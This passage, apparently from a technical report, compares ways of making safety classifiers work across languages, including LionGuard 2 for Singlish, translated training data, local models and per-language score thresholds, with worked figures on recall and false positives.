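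LionGuard 2's true lead over the other systems is probably smaller than these margins. The same four people created both LionGuard 2 and RabakBench, and they used a threshold of 0.5 for every system, although some of the others might have done better with thresholds suited to Singlish. Tan and colleagues also had native speakers write 391 test cases, on which LionGuard 2 was right 85.5% of the time in Chinese and 79.5% in Malay. But most of these cases are unsafe, so a classifier that flagged everything would have been right about 84% of the time in both languages.

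LionGuard 2 remained weak in Tamil, scoring 66.6 on the Tamil part of RabakBench, below Google's commercial service at 73.4. A version trained only on Singlish data scored 50.9 in Tamil, and adding machine translations of that data into Malay and Tamil lowered the score to 23.1. Tan and colleagues suspect that the translator, GPT-4o-mini, lost much of the toxicity or misunderstood the context, so that many translations no longer matched their labels. Translated data did work for Assamese and Sindhi, so the quality of the translator and the checks probably matters a great deal. LionGuard's frozen embeddings may be another reason for the weak Tamil results, because training can't improve how they represent Tamil.

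A local model also needs upkeep because slang changes, and the developers would probably have to retrain and retest the network whenever OpenAI changed its embedding model. Azime and colleagues' small guard for ten African languages shows that one inexpensive model can cover a larger region, though they tested it on prompts generated in the same way as its training data.

### A separate threshold for each language

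Setting a threshold for each language requires no retraining. The operator collects harmless texts in the language, scores them and picks a threshold that, for example, only 1% of them exceed. The operator then needs harmful texts in the language to measure recall at that threshold.

In the bell-curve example from the first section, this procedure fully corrects a score shift. The threshold moves down with the harmless scores, which brings recall from 37% back to 75%. The procedure doesn't help with a loss of separation, because the harmless scores haven't changed and it picks the same threshold as before.

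HaloGuard's results suggest that changing the threshold would not be enough for Indic languages. If scores for harmful and harmless content follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that reduced false positives from 68.5% to the English rate of 22.1% would also reduce recall from 94% to about 63%. English recall at that rate is 99.7%. HaloGuard has separate thresholds for different types of harm, but its report doesn't describe any for different languages.

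Aziz and colleagues often improved F1 with one or two local examples of each class, but meeting a strict limit on false positives requires many more. If an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among 100 harmless texts, the actual false-positive rate has a 95% chance of being between 0.03% and 3.6%. Using the tenth-highest score among 1,000 texts narrows the range to between 0.5% and 1.7%. The texts also have to resemble what users write, including harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

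The system must also recognise the language of each message to apply the right threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2.33 for English and 1.33 for a language with lower scores. If the system mistakes texts in the second language for English, it applies the higher threshold, and recall for those texts falls from 75% to 37%. A harmless English text mistaken for the second language has a 9% chance of being flagged instead of 1%. If these mistakes affected a random 10% of texts in the second language, overall recall for that language would fall only to 71%. But they are probably more common in short messages, dialects and unusual spellings, so some groups of users would get the wrong threshold most of the time.

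Both thresholds may be wrong for text that mixes the two languages. If scores for mixed text fall by half as much, the English threshold catches 57% of unsafe texts, and the lower threshold flags 3.4% of harmless ones. An operator with many users who mix languages could treat a common mixture, such as Singlish, as its own language and set a threshold from real examples.

### Costs, reach and the misses each method repairs

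The next table compares the five methods. Some entries in the last column are inferences, because most of the studies report F1 or AUROC but did not test which kind of miss the method fixed.

| Method | Data needed | Running cost | Languages reached | Misses it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated training data | Labelled English text and a good translator; over a million examples in the largest guards | No extra cost per message | 17 in PolyGuard, 46 in HaloGuard | Loss of separation; also score shift if both classes are translated |
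| Transfer from chosen languages | About 30,000 English examples, translated into 12 languages | Low, with a small model | 100 in CREST, with detailed results for far fewer | Loss of separation, if the base model knows the language |
| Translation before classification | No labelled data in the new language | A translation of every non-English message | Any language with a good translator; 17 tested | Loss of separation and score shift, but translation errors can remove information |
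| Local model | About 26,000 mostly local texts | One embedding per text and a tiny network | Singlish, English, Chinese and Malay, with weak results in Tamil | Loss of separation on local expressions |
| Threshold for each language | Hundreds to thousands of harmless texts per language, plus harmful ones to check recall | Language identification | Any language with suitable examples | Score shift only |

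Developers can combine these methods. For instance, a classifier trained on translations could handle most languages, with a local model for a region where it does poorly. Developers should set thresholds last, because retraining the classifier or changing the translator can shift the scores.
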